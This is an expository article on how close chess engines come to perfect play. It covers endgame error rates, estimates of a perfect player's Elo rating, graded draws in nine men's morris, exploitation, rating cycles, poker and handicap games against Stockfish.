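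The type of ending mattered more than the number of pieces. Stockfish's network missed 0.26% of the wins with a queen and rook against a pawn, but 4.3% with a bishop and knight against a pawn. Both endings have five pieces, including the kings.

### People in chess endings

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, graded human moves in the same way. They took positions with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million games on a free chess server and about a million games by the world's strongest tournament players. After removing positions where the player to move was already lost, they had 24.6 million decisions from the server and 880,000 from the tournaments. They called every decisive error a blunder.

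To describe how dangerous a position is, they divided the number of legal moves that are blunders by the number of all legal moves. Call this share β. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do better, and a simple model fits them quite well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

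β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online players and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. Putting these values into the formula gives the following approximate blunder rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders (β) | Online players | Top tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

So even very strong players often made mistakes when only one move in ten preserved the result. These rates are not directly comparable with Leela's, because Haque and colleagues tested every legal position of a given kind, including many that would never occur in a sensible game.

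The difficulty of the position mattered more than the strength of the player. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether a server player had blundered, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using β alone, their model was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% using only the two players' ratings. In a few common positions, higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. A player's error rate therefore depends heavily on which positions come up.

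### What tablebases add to Stockfish

These studies count errors but don't measure how many points were lost through them. The Stockfish project has measured this loss by matching each version against itself, giving one copy access to tablebases for all positions with up to six pieces. Once that copy can look up the position, it never errs and it exploits every mistake its opponent makes.

In fast games of ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, tablebases added between 14 and 17 Elo to every version from 6 to 11 (15.8 to version 8). They added only 7 to version 12, which introduced a neural network for evaluating positions, then 11 to version 13 and 7 to version 14. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they added 2.7 to version 15.

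A later test suggests that Stockfish has almost nothing left to gain from tablebases. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Uski reported 50,000 games between two copies of Stockfish 17.1, only one of which had tablebases. That copy won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a lead of 1.26 Elo with an error margin of 1.46. Draws can't explain the small lead, since the games started from unbalanced openings and only 45% were drawn.

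Measured by game results, Stockfish therefore has very little headroom left in endings with six or fewer pieces, at least in games against itself. It could still misplay the hardest of these endings without losing a measurable number of points, because they hardly ever arise and most games may be decided before so few pieces remain.

### How much carries over to full chess?

We can't use an error rate from one of these tests to estimate errors in a whole game of chess unless we know which test full chess resembles, because the rates differ too much. A player who makes 60 moves per game would commit a decisive error about once in 480 games at Leela's rate in four-piece endings, but more than four in every game at the awari programs' rate.

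A game's size alone doesn't determine how close its best players come to perfect play. Checkers has more than 500 million times as many positions as awari, yet awari's best programs made a decisive error about once every 13 moves. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the number of positions in a game from its decision complexity, or how hard it is to choose correct moves. They rated the games solved before checkers as low in one or both. Chess has an enormous number of positions and is also hard to play well, so we may learn little about it from success in small or simple games.

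The number of pieces gives a slightly better clue. In an older test by the Stockfish project, a development version of Stockfish 10 gained nothing from four-piece tablebases, about 9 Elo from five-piece tablebases and about 20 from six-piece tablebases. It evidently lost few points in the simplest endings and more as pieces were added. If the trend continued up to 32 pieces, most of the remaining errors would lie in the opening and middlegame, which tablebases don't cover. But larger tablebases also apply earlier and to more games, which would raise their value even if the error rate stayed the same.

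Middlegames may be harder than endings because a search normally has to stop and estimate, whereas in a four-piece ending it can often reach checkmate or a clear draw. But they may also be easier, because a balanced middlegame may have several moves that hold the result, while endings often have only one. Many middlegame positions could be quite safe by Anderson and colleagues' measure, β, but calculating it would require the positions' exact values, which we don't have.

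Even without those values, inconsistent evaluations can reveal an engine's errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela on pairs of positions that must have the same value. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it. Swapping the colours of all the pieces and mirroring the board also leaves the value unchanged for the player to move. When Leela's evaluations of two such positions differ widely, at least one evaluation must be wrong.

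The test used 400,000 positions from a database of games, and Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation. On Leela's scale, a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win 1. After forced moves, the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. After the move that Leela itself recommended, it shifted by more than 0.5 in about 0.03%. In one of those cases, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force mate. After that move, its estimate fell to zero.

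The large contradictions are rare, but their frequency doesn't tell us the rate of decisive errors. An engine can misjudge a position and still choose a sound move, and it can be wrong about both positions in a pair without contradicting itself. Searching eight times as many positions made the engine stronger and reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but didn't eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's evaluations disagree. On the strongest version they tested, it found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling did.

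## What rating would a perfect chess player have?

Researchers can count errors exactly only in endings with a few pieces. For the full game, people have often tried to estimate a perfect player's Elo rating and compare it with engines' ratings. Their estimates range from about 3,200, which is below the ratings of today's engines, to about 25,000.

Each of these estimates implies something about how many points a known player would take from a perfect one. If chess is a draw, and an engine draws a share d of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, then

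perfect player's rating = engine's rating + 400 · log10((2 − d)/d).

An engine that drew one game in 50 against a perfect player and lost the rest would be rated 798 points lower, and one that drew one in 1,000 would be rated about 1,320 points lower. Nobody has a perfect player to test engines against, so this draw rate is unknown, and people have had to estimate the perfect player's rating in other ways.

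### Extending the draw rate to 100%

Strong engines draw with each other more often than weak ones do. In *Perfect play*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Karlsson suggested plotting draw rates against ratings, fitting a curve and finding the rating at which it reaches 100%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that engines rated 2800 draw 40% of their games with equals and engines rated 3300 draw 60%. A straight line through these two points rises by 4 percentage points per 100 Elo, so the remaining 40 points take another 1,000 Elo and the line reaches 100% at 4300. If the engines rated 3300 drew 70% instead, the line would reach 100% at 3800. A fairly small change in the data, or in the openings that produced it, moves the estimate by 500 points.

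Actual estimates vary just as much. In a comment on *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026), a reader called jbuczyna recalled getting about 3800 this way around 2010, but now thinks 3700 might be closer. In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos estimated that the engine Komodo would draw every game against itself, and gain nothing from extra time, at a rating of 3700 to 3800.

Later in *Perfect play*, a contributor called megamau used games from CCRL, a team that has rated chess engines since 2005. Among games between engines rated within 20 points of each other, a straight line through the draw rates reached 100% at a rating of 4400. A curve fitted better, but Laskos preferred the line, suspecting that many of the strongest engines drew too often because they were related. Laskos had estimated 4450 by adding up the shrinking gains from extra thinking time, and thought a perfect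 player's rating lay between 3800 and 5000.

The highest of these figures, 5237, comes from *God's Chess Rating* (Rutman, 2021). It is the rating at which a line through the draw rates of humans and engines together reaches 100%. Rutman offered it as a lower bound. A draw rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve should flatten near that level, and the true rating could be much higher.

All these estimates assume that a trend among imperfect players continues beyond the data. They also treat a 100% draw rate as a sign of perfect play, but H. G. Muller pointed out in Karlsson's thread that imperfect players can draw every game too.

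The estimate also depends on the openings used. By this method, the recent Stockfish versions that drew 100 games in a row from the normal starting position are already perfect. But newer versions still beat older ones from unbalanced openings, where the same method would put a perfect player's rating hundreds of points higher. In *Chess is a Draw*, Graham Laight wrote that older charts had suggested a maximum rating well over 4000, but that a new result, if confirmed, would point to about 3700.

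### Extending the search depth

Another method starts by measuring how much stronger an engine gets as it searches deeper. In 2013 Ferreira had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at search depths from 6 to 20 half-moves. The fitted gain was 66.3 Elo per additional half-move. Ferreira also compared Houdini's moves with those of the grandmasters in that year's Candidates Tournament, and estimated from this that Houdini at depth 20 would have a rating of about 2894 on the human scale.

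If a typical game lasts 40 moves by each side, or 80 half-moves, a search to depth 80 should reach the end of most games. Extending the line gives

2,894 + (80 − 20) × 66.3 = 6,872.

Games between engines tend to be longer, though. A large collection of computer games from 2000 to 2007 averaged 64 moves by each side, and the same calculation with that length gives 10,054.

But the gain per half-move shrinks as search gets deeper, as Ferreira's own experiment showed. In the Stockfish project's tests, described earlier, an extra half-move was worth 186 Elo at depth 8 but only 52 at depth 17, a decline of about 13% per half-move. If Houdini's gain of 66.3 Elo shrank at that rate from depth 20 onwards, all further search would add only about 436 points, for a limit of about 3,330. That limit isn't credible either, because engines have since passed it on several lists, but the calculation shows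 that the answer depends almost entirely on how we assume the gain changes with depth.

In *Doubling of time control*, a contributor called Ajedrecista ran into the same problem when fitting a curve to the gains from extra thinking time. One version let the engine's expected score against a ten-second version of itself approach 100%, so its rating could rise without limit. Lowering that maximum score from 100% to 99.3% improved the fit and capped the total gain at about 863 Elo.

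Depth is also a poor measure of how much an engine has examined. As Laskos pointed out in that thread, modern engines follow some lines far beyond the nominal depth and cut others short. An engine that reports depth 80 may still have missed the only winning move near the start of its search.

### Players who choose moves at random

Even a player who picks legal moves at random will occasionally play a perfect game. This gives an upper bound on a perfect player's rating, if the Elo formula holds across enormous rating gaps.

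A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves per position, and Claude Shannon took a typical game to last about 40 moves by each side. To be as harsh as possible on the random player, suppose that chess is a draw and that only one of the 35 moves ever holds it. The chance of finding that move 40 times in a row is

(1/35)^40 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−62.

The random player then draws, which is worth half a point, so its expected score E is at least 8.6 × 10^−63. The largest possible gap to a perfect player is therefore

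400 · log10(1/E − 1) ≈ 400 × 62.06 ≈ 24,800.

A random mover earned a rating of 477 in a tournament of more than 50 chess programs, many of them deliberately silly. Adding this to the gap gives an upper bound of about 25,300 on a perfect player's rating. The published calculation rounded E up to 5 × 10^−62, which gives 24,997.

The bound falls if the weaker player avoids ridiculous moves. Suppose every position has three sensible moves, one of which always holds the draw, and the player chooses among them at random. Then E is at least ½ × (1/3)^40, or about 4 × 10^−20, and the gap is at most about 7,750. Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, is surely stronger than such a player, so a perfect player's rating can't exceed roughly 10,640. The published figure, 10,602, is again slightly lower because of rounding.

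Both bounds rise with the length of the game. With 64 moves instead of 40, they are about 40,100 and 15,200, and a perfect player who prolonged the game could raise them further. Rutman used a similar argument with 20 moves per game and 20 choices per move, but only to show that a perfect player's rating should be finite.

These bounds are so high because they assume that every position has only one correct move. Many positions have several drawing moves, so the true gap is probably far smaller. The starting figure of 477 is also doubtful, since about a third of the programs in that tournament did worse than random. But an error of several hundred points is small compared with a gap of 24,800.

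### Average error per move

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies computer cheating in chess, judges players by their moves instead of their results. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) showed that measures of move quality track Elo ratings smoothly.

An engine evaluates the best move in a position and the move the player chose. If the best move is worth +0.48 pawns and the player's move −0.27, the error is 0.75. Regan scales errors down when one side is well ahead, because people make larger ones in such positions. Stronger players make smaller errors on average, so one can fit a line to the averages and extend it to an error of zero. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, obtained

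rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error.

The fit gives a rating of 2,689 for an average error of 0.0572 pawns per move, which was typical of players rated 2700, and a rating of 3,571 for zero error. It used only players rated 2200 to 2700, so the last 870 points, those above 2700, are extrapolation.

Regan found the result reasonable because if a player rated 2800 could draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, the opponent's rating would be at most 2800 + 798, or about 3600. He made the same argument about Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, in *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012). The draw rate of one in 50 is a guess.

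Later data changed the estimate. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan used almost three million positions and found that unscaled errors put perfect play at no more than 3200, while scaled errors put it near 3400. Both lines fitted the data extremely well, so the choice of scaling alone changed the estimate by about 200 points. The two engines that judged the moves were rated 3337 and 3354 on CCRL's list, both above the unscaled estimate for perfect play.

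*A Strange Horizon* (Regan, 2019) used more games and estimated a perfect player's rating at slightly under 3300 with a straight line and about 3500 with a curve. In the course notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, a straight line fitted to data from the second half of 2024 gave 3193. Using how often players chose the engine's top move instead, and extrapolating to 100%, gave a rating above 5000.

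A reader of the 2016 post suggested a reason for the low figures. A player has zero error if the engine can't find better moves, so the line may lead to the judging engine's rating rather than a perfect player's. Regan agreed that the figure represents perfect play as judged by that engine. According to the notes from 2025, the strength of the analysis is about 3,100 to 3,200 because the engines run with limited time and depth. The estimate of 3,193 falls in that range.

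Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the judging engine. It assumes that a top engine, slightly randomised so that nobody could prepare a winning line against it, would score at least 10–15% against any opponent. These scores correspond to gaps of 382 and 301 rating points. Stockfish was then rated 3226 by the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), so perfect play would be rated about 3530 to 3610.

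Stockfish has since reached 3707 on the TCEC list, according to Chessdom's *New record*. If that scale had stayed fixed, the 2017 version would score only about 6% against the newer version, and Regan's assumption would be wrong. But the scale may have drifted as new engines joined the list.

By 2025 Regan considered it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against any opponent, at long time controls and with some randomisation. This would limit a perfect player to about 200 rating points above Stockfish, in the 3800s. One piece of evidence is that Stockfish 14 scored about 40% against version 17 from balanced openings and 28% from unbalanced ones. But the few years of progress between those versions may be small compared with the remaining distance to perfect play.

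### Friedel's limit of 4000

Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, predicted in July 2026 that no human or computer would ever exceed 4000 Elo. He explained his reasoning in August, largely through a conversation in which ChatGPT tried to guess it. He argued that chess is essentially a draw, so a computer that calculates deeply enough can steer any position to at least a draw. He estimated that this happens at around 4000, after which a player can no longer beat opponents of similar strength.

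The first part of this is sound, except that nobody can save a lost position against perfect play. If the starting position is a draw, a perfect defender can hold it against any opponent, regardless of computing power. No one could average more than half the points against such a defender, so a head-to-head match could never justify rating anyone higher.

But the argument works just as well with any other number. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would move the limit to 5000 and change nothing else. To calculate a limit, Friedel would need to know how often players with known ratings draw against a perfect player, which the article doesn't estimate. The article includes a graph by ChatGPT in which ratings level off at 4000, but Friedel had asked for a curve that did this.

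### One engine, several ratings

Some lists already have engines above Friedel's limit. *Breaking the 4000 Barrier* (2023) noted that Stockfish 15.1 had passed 4000 on CCRL's list for Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. That was more than 250 points above the highest rating on the other CCRL lists in the comparison. By November 2025 at least four engines on the Chess960 list had ratings above 4050 (CCRL, 2025). In February 2026 CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103.

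Nobody takes this as evidence that these engines play better than a perfect player would. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 4081 on the Chess960 list in November 2025, but only 3792 on the blitz list that CCRL computed in May 2026, even though the blitz entry ran on eight processors. The lists use different games, opponents and starting positions. Some of the 960 starting positions probably give White a larger advantage than the standard one does, and unbalanced positions widen rating gaps. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) linked to five separate CCRL lists.

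How draws are treated also changes the rating scale. When Ed Schröder left draws out of a rating list in the thread opened by Blass, Stockfish 13 was rated 4098.

The pool of opponents can raise or lower a rating. Replying to jeremyRutman in the forum thread *God's chess rating*, DiogenesDue pointed out that if everyone in a new pool started at 100, a rating of 1500 would be as unreachable there as 5500 is now. Someone could also raise the top rating almost as high as they liked by writing a long series of exploitable programs, each of which always beat the next.

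A pool of very strong players would have the opposite effect. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical perfect player who wins 12 games against an almost perfect one, loses none and draws 123,765. The gap between them would be about 0.03 Elo.

For each estimate, the next table shows how often Stockfish 17.1, rated 3792 on CCRL's blitz scale, would have to draw against a perfect player if the estimate were on the same scale. Several estimates come from other scales, so the table is useful only for seeing how much they disagree.

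| Estimate | Source or method | Games Stockfish would draw | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,571 | Average error, Regan | None possible: Stockfish would have to win more often than it lost | The judging engine recognises perfect moves |
| 3,800 | Draw rates, jbuczyna | 98% | Trends in draw rates continue |
| 4,000 | Friedel | 46% | No calculation given |
| 4,400 | Draw rates, *Perfect play* | 6% | A linear trend in one list's games |
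| 5,237 | Draw rates, Rutman | 1 in 2,000 | A linear trend across humans and engines |
| 6,872 | Search depth | 1 in 25 million | A constant gain per half-move and games of 40 moves |
| 10,602 | Random sensible moves (upper bound) | 1 in 50 quadrillion | One drawing move among three, 40 times in a row |

The estimates differ by thousands of points partly because people extended different trends and partly because they had no common scale. In *Perfect play*, Uri Blass objected that a perfect player has no rating until we know its opponents and their opponents. Laskos replied that we could specify them. A tablebase covering all 32 pieces could play today's engines, and the results would give it a rating.

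Laskos became more cautious after another member of the *Doubling of time control* thread observed in November 2020 that Stockfish 12 had already reached about 3700 on CCRL's scale and had lost only 13 of 1,390 blitz games. Laskos then withdrew some earlier general claims about rating limits, draw rates and the value of extra time, which hold only for particular openings, opponents and ways of counting draws. Laskos now thought that a player that set traps for each imperfect engine it faced might have no upper limit on its rating against them, while a 32-piece tablebase might rank below many of those engines.

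Even if we fixed the opponents, openings and thinking time, a perfect player's rating would still depend on how it played drawn positions. These often have several moves that keep the draw, and we would have to specify how the player chooses among them.

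## Is a player who never errs also the one who wins most?

Moves that keep a draw can differ greatly in how hard they are for the opponent to answer. Suppose two moves hold the draw in some position. After the first, all 30 of the opponent's legal replies also hold it, while after the second, only one of the 30 does and the rest lose. Both moves keep the game-theoretic value, so a perfect player may choose either.

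We assume that the player wins if the opponent errs here and draws otherwise. An opponent who replies at random errs 29 times in 30 after the tricky move. For human opponents, we can use Anderson and colleagues' model of blunders in chess endings. It gives an error chance of 29/(29 + c) here, where c is higher for stronger players.

| Opponent | Chance of an error after the tricky move | Score after the easy move | Score after the tricky move |
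|---|---|---|---|
| Replies at random | 97% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Online player (c = 15) | 66% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Careful tournament player (c = 100) | 22% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Never errs | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Against the careful player, the tricky move is worth 79 Elo more than the easy one. If five such choices came up in every game, a player who always took the tricky move would win 72% of its games, while one who always took the easy move would draw them all. Neither would ever make a decisive error. The choice matters unless the opponent is also perfect.

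The example is simplified, because the number of safe replies is a crude measure of difficulty. If a player captures a queen and the only safe reply is to recapture, almost anyone will find it.

Games between people suggest that positions of equal value differ in difficulty. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined how people scored on the chess site Lichess from 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within 0.1 of zero. After adjustment for the players' ratings, White's score typically differed from the expected score by about two percentage points, favouring White in some positions and Black in others.

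Park checked that this was not noise by measuring each position twice, using separate groups of accounts. The result was 0.69 on a scale where 0 means the first measurement doesn't predict the second and 1 means the difference carries over in full. The side that did worse also spent longer thinking. But people choose their openings, so some of the difference may come from who plays each position. The difference is also small, at two percentage points or about 14 Elo, although a perfect player's drawing moves could lead to far more lopsided positions than these.

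### Three players who never err

Consider three ways to choose among moves that keep the game-theoretic value:

- The random player picks any of them with equal probability.
- The fast player does the same in drawn positions, but wins as quickly as possible and loses as slowly as possible.
- The guided player lets Stockfish choose from the list of safe moves.

If chess is a draw, the random player and the fast player would get the same results from the normal starting position. Neither would ever reach a lost position, so the rule about losing slowly would never apply. Both would win every won position, because every game must end and neither would ever give up the win, though the fast player would finish sooner. Their results could differ only from a lost starting position, where holding out longer gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

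The guided player could do much better than either. Most first moves in chess probably keep the draw, so the random player would be as likely to open with a rook's pawn as with a central one. Over the next few moves it might give up a pawn or leave its pieces on poor squares, because its rule doesn't distinguish comfortable draws from difficult ones. It would probably drift into positions where few moves still draw, and then find one of them every time. Its opponent would usually have many safe moves and few chances to make a losing mistake.

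The random player might therefore draw with almost everyone. As an extreme, invented example, suppose it won two games out of 100 against grandmasters rated 2700 and drew the rest. Its rating would be about 2707. If Stockfish scored 99 out of 100 against the same grandmasters, its rating would be about 3500, but Stockfish still could not outscore the random player in a match.

Nobody has tested this argument in full chess, because nobody can list the moves that keep the value of a middlegame position. The random player would also punish every decisive error, and weak opponents might make many of them even from comfortable positions. We don't know which effect would be larger.

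### Nine men's morris

Researchers have run this kind of test in nine men's morris. Each player places nine stones on a board of 24 points, then slides them along its lines. Making a row of three removes one of the opponent's stones, and a player loses when reduced to two stones or unable to move. The game is a draw with perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) reports that a program relying only on the exact value of each position (win, draw or loss) draws many games even against novices.

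Gévay and Danner wanted a program that would still never err but would win more often. They grouped the game's 27 billion positions by how many stones each player had on the board and how many each still had to place. They then gave each group a value, which is the average score under perfect play across all its positions, with either player to move and a draw counting as half a point. For example, with all stones placed, six stones against three is worth about 0.61 to the player with six. Most of these positions are drawn, and the player with six stones wins the rest.

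The program then worked backwards from the ends of games, as in an ordinary solution, but with many grades of draw between a win and a loss. The grade of a drawn position depends on which group the game will settle in if both players aim for the best group they can reach. Between two drawing moves, the program picks the one with the higher grade. The calculation took a day and a half on a laptop processor.

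Gévay and Danner also tried ranking the groups by the difference in stones alone. They tested both versions, and a plain program without grades, against an ordinary game-playing program that made mistakes. The plain program is the nine men's morris equivalent of the fast player. The table shows the share of games each program won, in matches of at least 200 games.

| Positions the opponent searched per move | No grades | Graded by average score | Graded by stone difference |
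|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 million | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.2–0.4 million | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| 0.4–0.8 million | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| 0.8–1.6 million | 12% | 25% | 32% |

None of the three can lose from the starting position, so the remaining games were draws. Against the weakest opponent, the plain program came out 60 Elo ahead and the version graded by average score came out 225 ahead, so two error-free players were 165 Elo apart against the same opponent. At the strongest setting the gap was only 47 Elo, as we would expect when an opponent makes fewer mistakes.

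The version graded by average score also did better against human players. On a public games site, it won 18 of 36 games against players with the master title, while the plain program won 11 of 47. It also won 6 of 19 games against the site's strongest player. These samples are small, but a difference as large as the one against the masters would be unlikely if the two programs were equally good at winning.

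The grades could probably be improved. About 64% of drawn positions, including the starting position, have a grade of zero, so the grades don't distinguish between them. The method worked better in Lasker morris, a variant in which players have ten stones and may place or move one on any turn. That game is also a draw, but its starting position has a high grade for the first player. The graded program won all 16 games when moving first and 15 of 17 when moving second, although it met few strong opponents.

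Gévay and Danner also tried a rule very close to the worked example above. Among the best moves, the program chose the one that left the opponent with the fewest correct replies. This had no significant effect on the results, perhaps because the only correct reply was often obvious, such as blocking a mill. Steering towards positions that are hard to hold over many moves worked better than setting a problem for the next move.

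### When a losing move scores best

All these players refuse to make a decisive error. A player who knows its opponent well enough may score more by making one. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, give an example from tic-tac-toe with three kinds of play:

- The player opens in the centre, the opponent replies correctly, and the game is drawn.
- The player opens in a corner, which is just as sound, but this opponent is known to reply badly and lose.
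- The opponent opens in the centre, and the player answers with a move that loses against correct play. This particular opponent is known to go wrong and lose instead.

If the player has misjudged the opponent, the corner opening still leads to a draw with perfect play, but the losing move turns the draw into a loss. If the opponent has the known weakness with probability p and otherwise plays perfectly, the losing move scores p on average and the safe draw scores ½. The losing move is therefore the better choice when p is above ½.

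In chess, a gamble can also end in a draw. Let w and l be the chances that it wins and loses, and let q be the chance that the opponent loses after the best safe move. The gamble scores ½ + (w − l)/2 and the safe move ½ + q/2, so the gamble is better only if w − l is greater than q. Gambles therefore become less attractive as safe moves set better traps. Against the careful player in the worked example, where q is 22%, a gamble that won 60% of the time and lost 40% would not be worth taking, because the difference is only 20 percentage points.

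The best response to a weak opponent can also be more cautious than perfect play. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro could try a tactic that would win immediately at least half the time against any opponent but otherwise leave it three points of material behind. Trying it was probably right against a perfect opponent, but an unnecessary risk against a much weaker one, who would probably have lost the endgame anyway. Obscuro doesn't model its opponents, and its designers accepted that it might beat weak players less often than a program built to exploit them.

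Some engines for ordinary chess already make a limited attempt at this. Lc0 (2023), the project behind Leela, added a setting called contempt, which adjusts the engine's predictions of wins, draws and losses to the rating difference between the players. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of setting Leela up to play White against someone rated 400 points lower, which makes it look for sharper play. Lc0 warns that high values lead towards overplaying, and gives no match results to show how many points the setting gains. A rating is also an incomplete description of an opponent, because two players with the same rating can have different weaknesses.

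A player with a complete description of its opponent could do far better. If an engine always chooses the same move in the same position, a player needs to find only one sequence of moves that ends with the engine checkmated, and can then repeat it to win every game with that colour. A player with such a sequence for each colour would score 100%, for which the Elo formula gives no finite rating gap.

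That is why Regan's limit on a perfect player's rating assumes that the engine varies its moves. In the University at Buffalo notes, the limit covers every possible opponent, so if it holds, it applies to an opponent designed to beat only this engine as well as to players who never err.

### Cycles that a rating cannot represent

A player who specializes in beating one engine may do badly against everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialist scores 60% against the engine by playing an unsound line that the engine misunderstands. The engine scores 55% against a solid player who is slightly weaker overall but knows how to refute that line. The solid player scores 60% against the specialist, so none of the three beats both of the others.

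| Match | Actual score | Elo gap from that match |
|---|---|---|
| Trapper against engine | 60% | +70 |
| Engine against solid player | 55% | +35 |
| Trapper against solid player | 40% | −70 |

The first two results imply that the trapper is 105 points stronger than the solid player and should score about 65% against them, but the trapper actually scores 40%. No three ratings can fit all three results. If the three players meet equally often, the best-fitting ratings put the solid player about 23 points above the engine, even though the engine wins their match.

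*Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that Elo has this limitation because it summarises each player's strength in a single number. Methods that give each player several numbers can represent some cycles, but they no longer put everyone in a single order.

In a game that is drawn with perfect play, nobody beats a perfect player on average, so it cannot be part of a cycle in which each player beats the next. But its results can still be inconsistent with a single scale of strength. For example, it might draw every game with an engine and beat a player who sets traps, while that player beats the engine.

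Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in more than a billion games between people. Cycles were most common at middling ratings, around 1300 to 1700, and rarer towards the top and bottom. But these games show only the styles that people happened to use, and few players devote themselves to beating one opponent, so the rarity of cycles near the top may not mean that they hardly matter among very strong players.

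*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. The programs don't play Go well, yet they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. A sound player who was weaker than KataGo but didn't share its blind spot could lose to KataGo and still beat these programs, so that each of the three beats one of the others and loses to the other.

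### Perfect play and best responses in poker

Researchers have calculated an almost perfect strategy for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, as well as the best responses to several weaker strategies. Because each player has hidden cards, perfect play means a partly random strategy that guarantees at least the game's value on average.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called Cepheus that comes extremely close to playing without error. Even a best response, the strategy that wins the most against Cepheus, would win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the basic unit of stakes) per game. At that rate, someone could play 12 hours a day for 70 years without being able to show reliably that Cepheus was imperfect.

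Cepheus also beats people, winning 87 units per game from the top fifth of its website's regular visitors and 225 from the bottom fifth. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 against a weaker opponent.

But Cepheus wins much less than it could against opponents with exploitable habits. The table shows how much three older programs lost to Cepheus and how much each would lose to the strategy that best exploits it.

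| Program | Lost to Cepheus | Would lose to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |

A best response to Hyperborean 2009 would win about 23 times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 was also much easier to exploit than its predecessor, yet it lost slightly less to Cepheus.

For years, the leading poker programs beat each other by tiny margins, and each year's best outperformed the older ones, so they seemed to be approaching perfect play. In 2011, researchers found a fast way to calculate best responses and discovered that programs with nearly equal results differed widely in how much a well-informed opponent could win from them.

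## What do handicap games reveal that even games hide?

Top chess engines draw nearly every balanced game with each other and win nearly every game against people, so neither set of results shows their progress any longer. Matches between people and engines have been too one-sided to interest players or spectators for more than 20 years, according to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024).

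By the Elo formula, an engine rated 800 points above its opponent should score 99.0%. If the engine improves by another 100 points, it should score 99.4%, and a tester would probably need thousands of games to notice the difference. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement would raise its score from 50% to 64%. A handicap that brings the stronger side's score back towards 50% therefore makes further progress easier to detect.

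### Stockfish with pieces missing

In 2023 the blogger titotal tested how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14. Titotal was rated 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid on Lichess, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Stockfish played at Lichess's highest level, with one second per move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | What happened |
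|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | titotal won nine |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins each |
| Rook | About 50 | titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win one |
| Knight | A few | Stockfish won them all |

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn), each side starts with 39 points, so Stockfish has 30 without its queen. If all the bishops and knights come off, titotal leads by 27 to 18, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was harder to use because it starts in the corner and joins the game late. By then Stockfish had usually won back much of the material.

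titotal concluded that some handicaps are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and drew lessons from this about conflicts between people and AI.

The effect is suspiciously large, though. titotal, rated about 1100, put Stockfish's rating at 3549, yet removing Stockfish's two bishops was enough to close the gap of almost 2,450 points. Kaufman, whom titotal quoted, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to a player near the level of international master (the title below grandmaster), but only about 600 to one rated 1800. For a typical eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, because weak players soon lose the extra piece. By this reasoning, two bishops should be worth far less than 2,450 points to a player at titotal's level. The two ratings come from different pools, but that can hardly explain the whole discrepancy. Stockfish was probably playing these games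 far below its usual strength.

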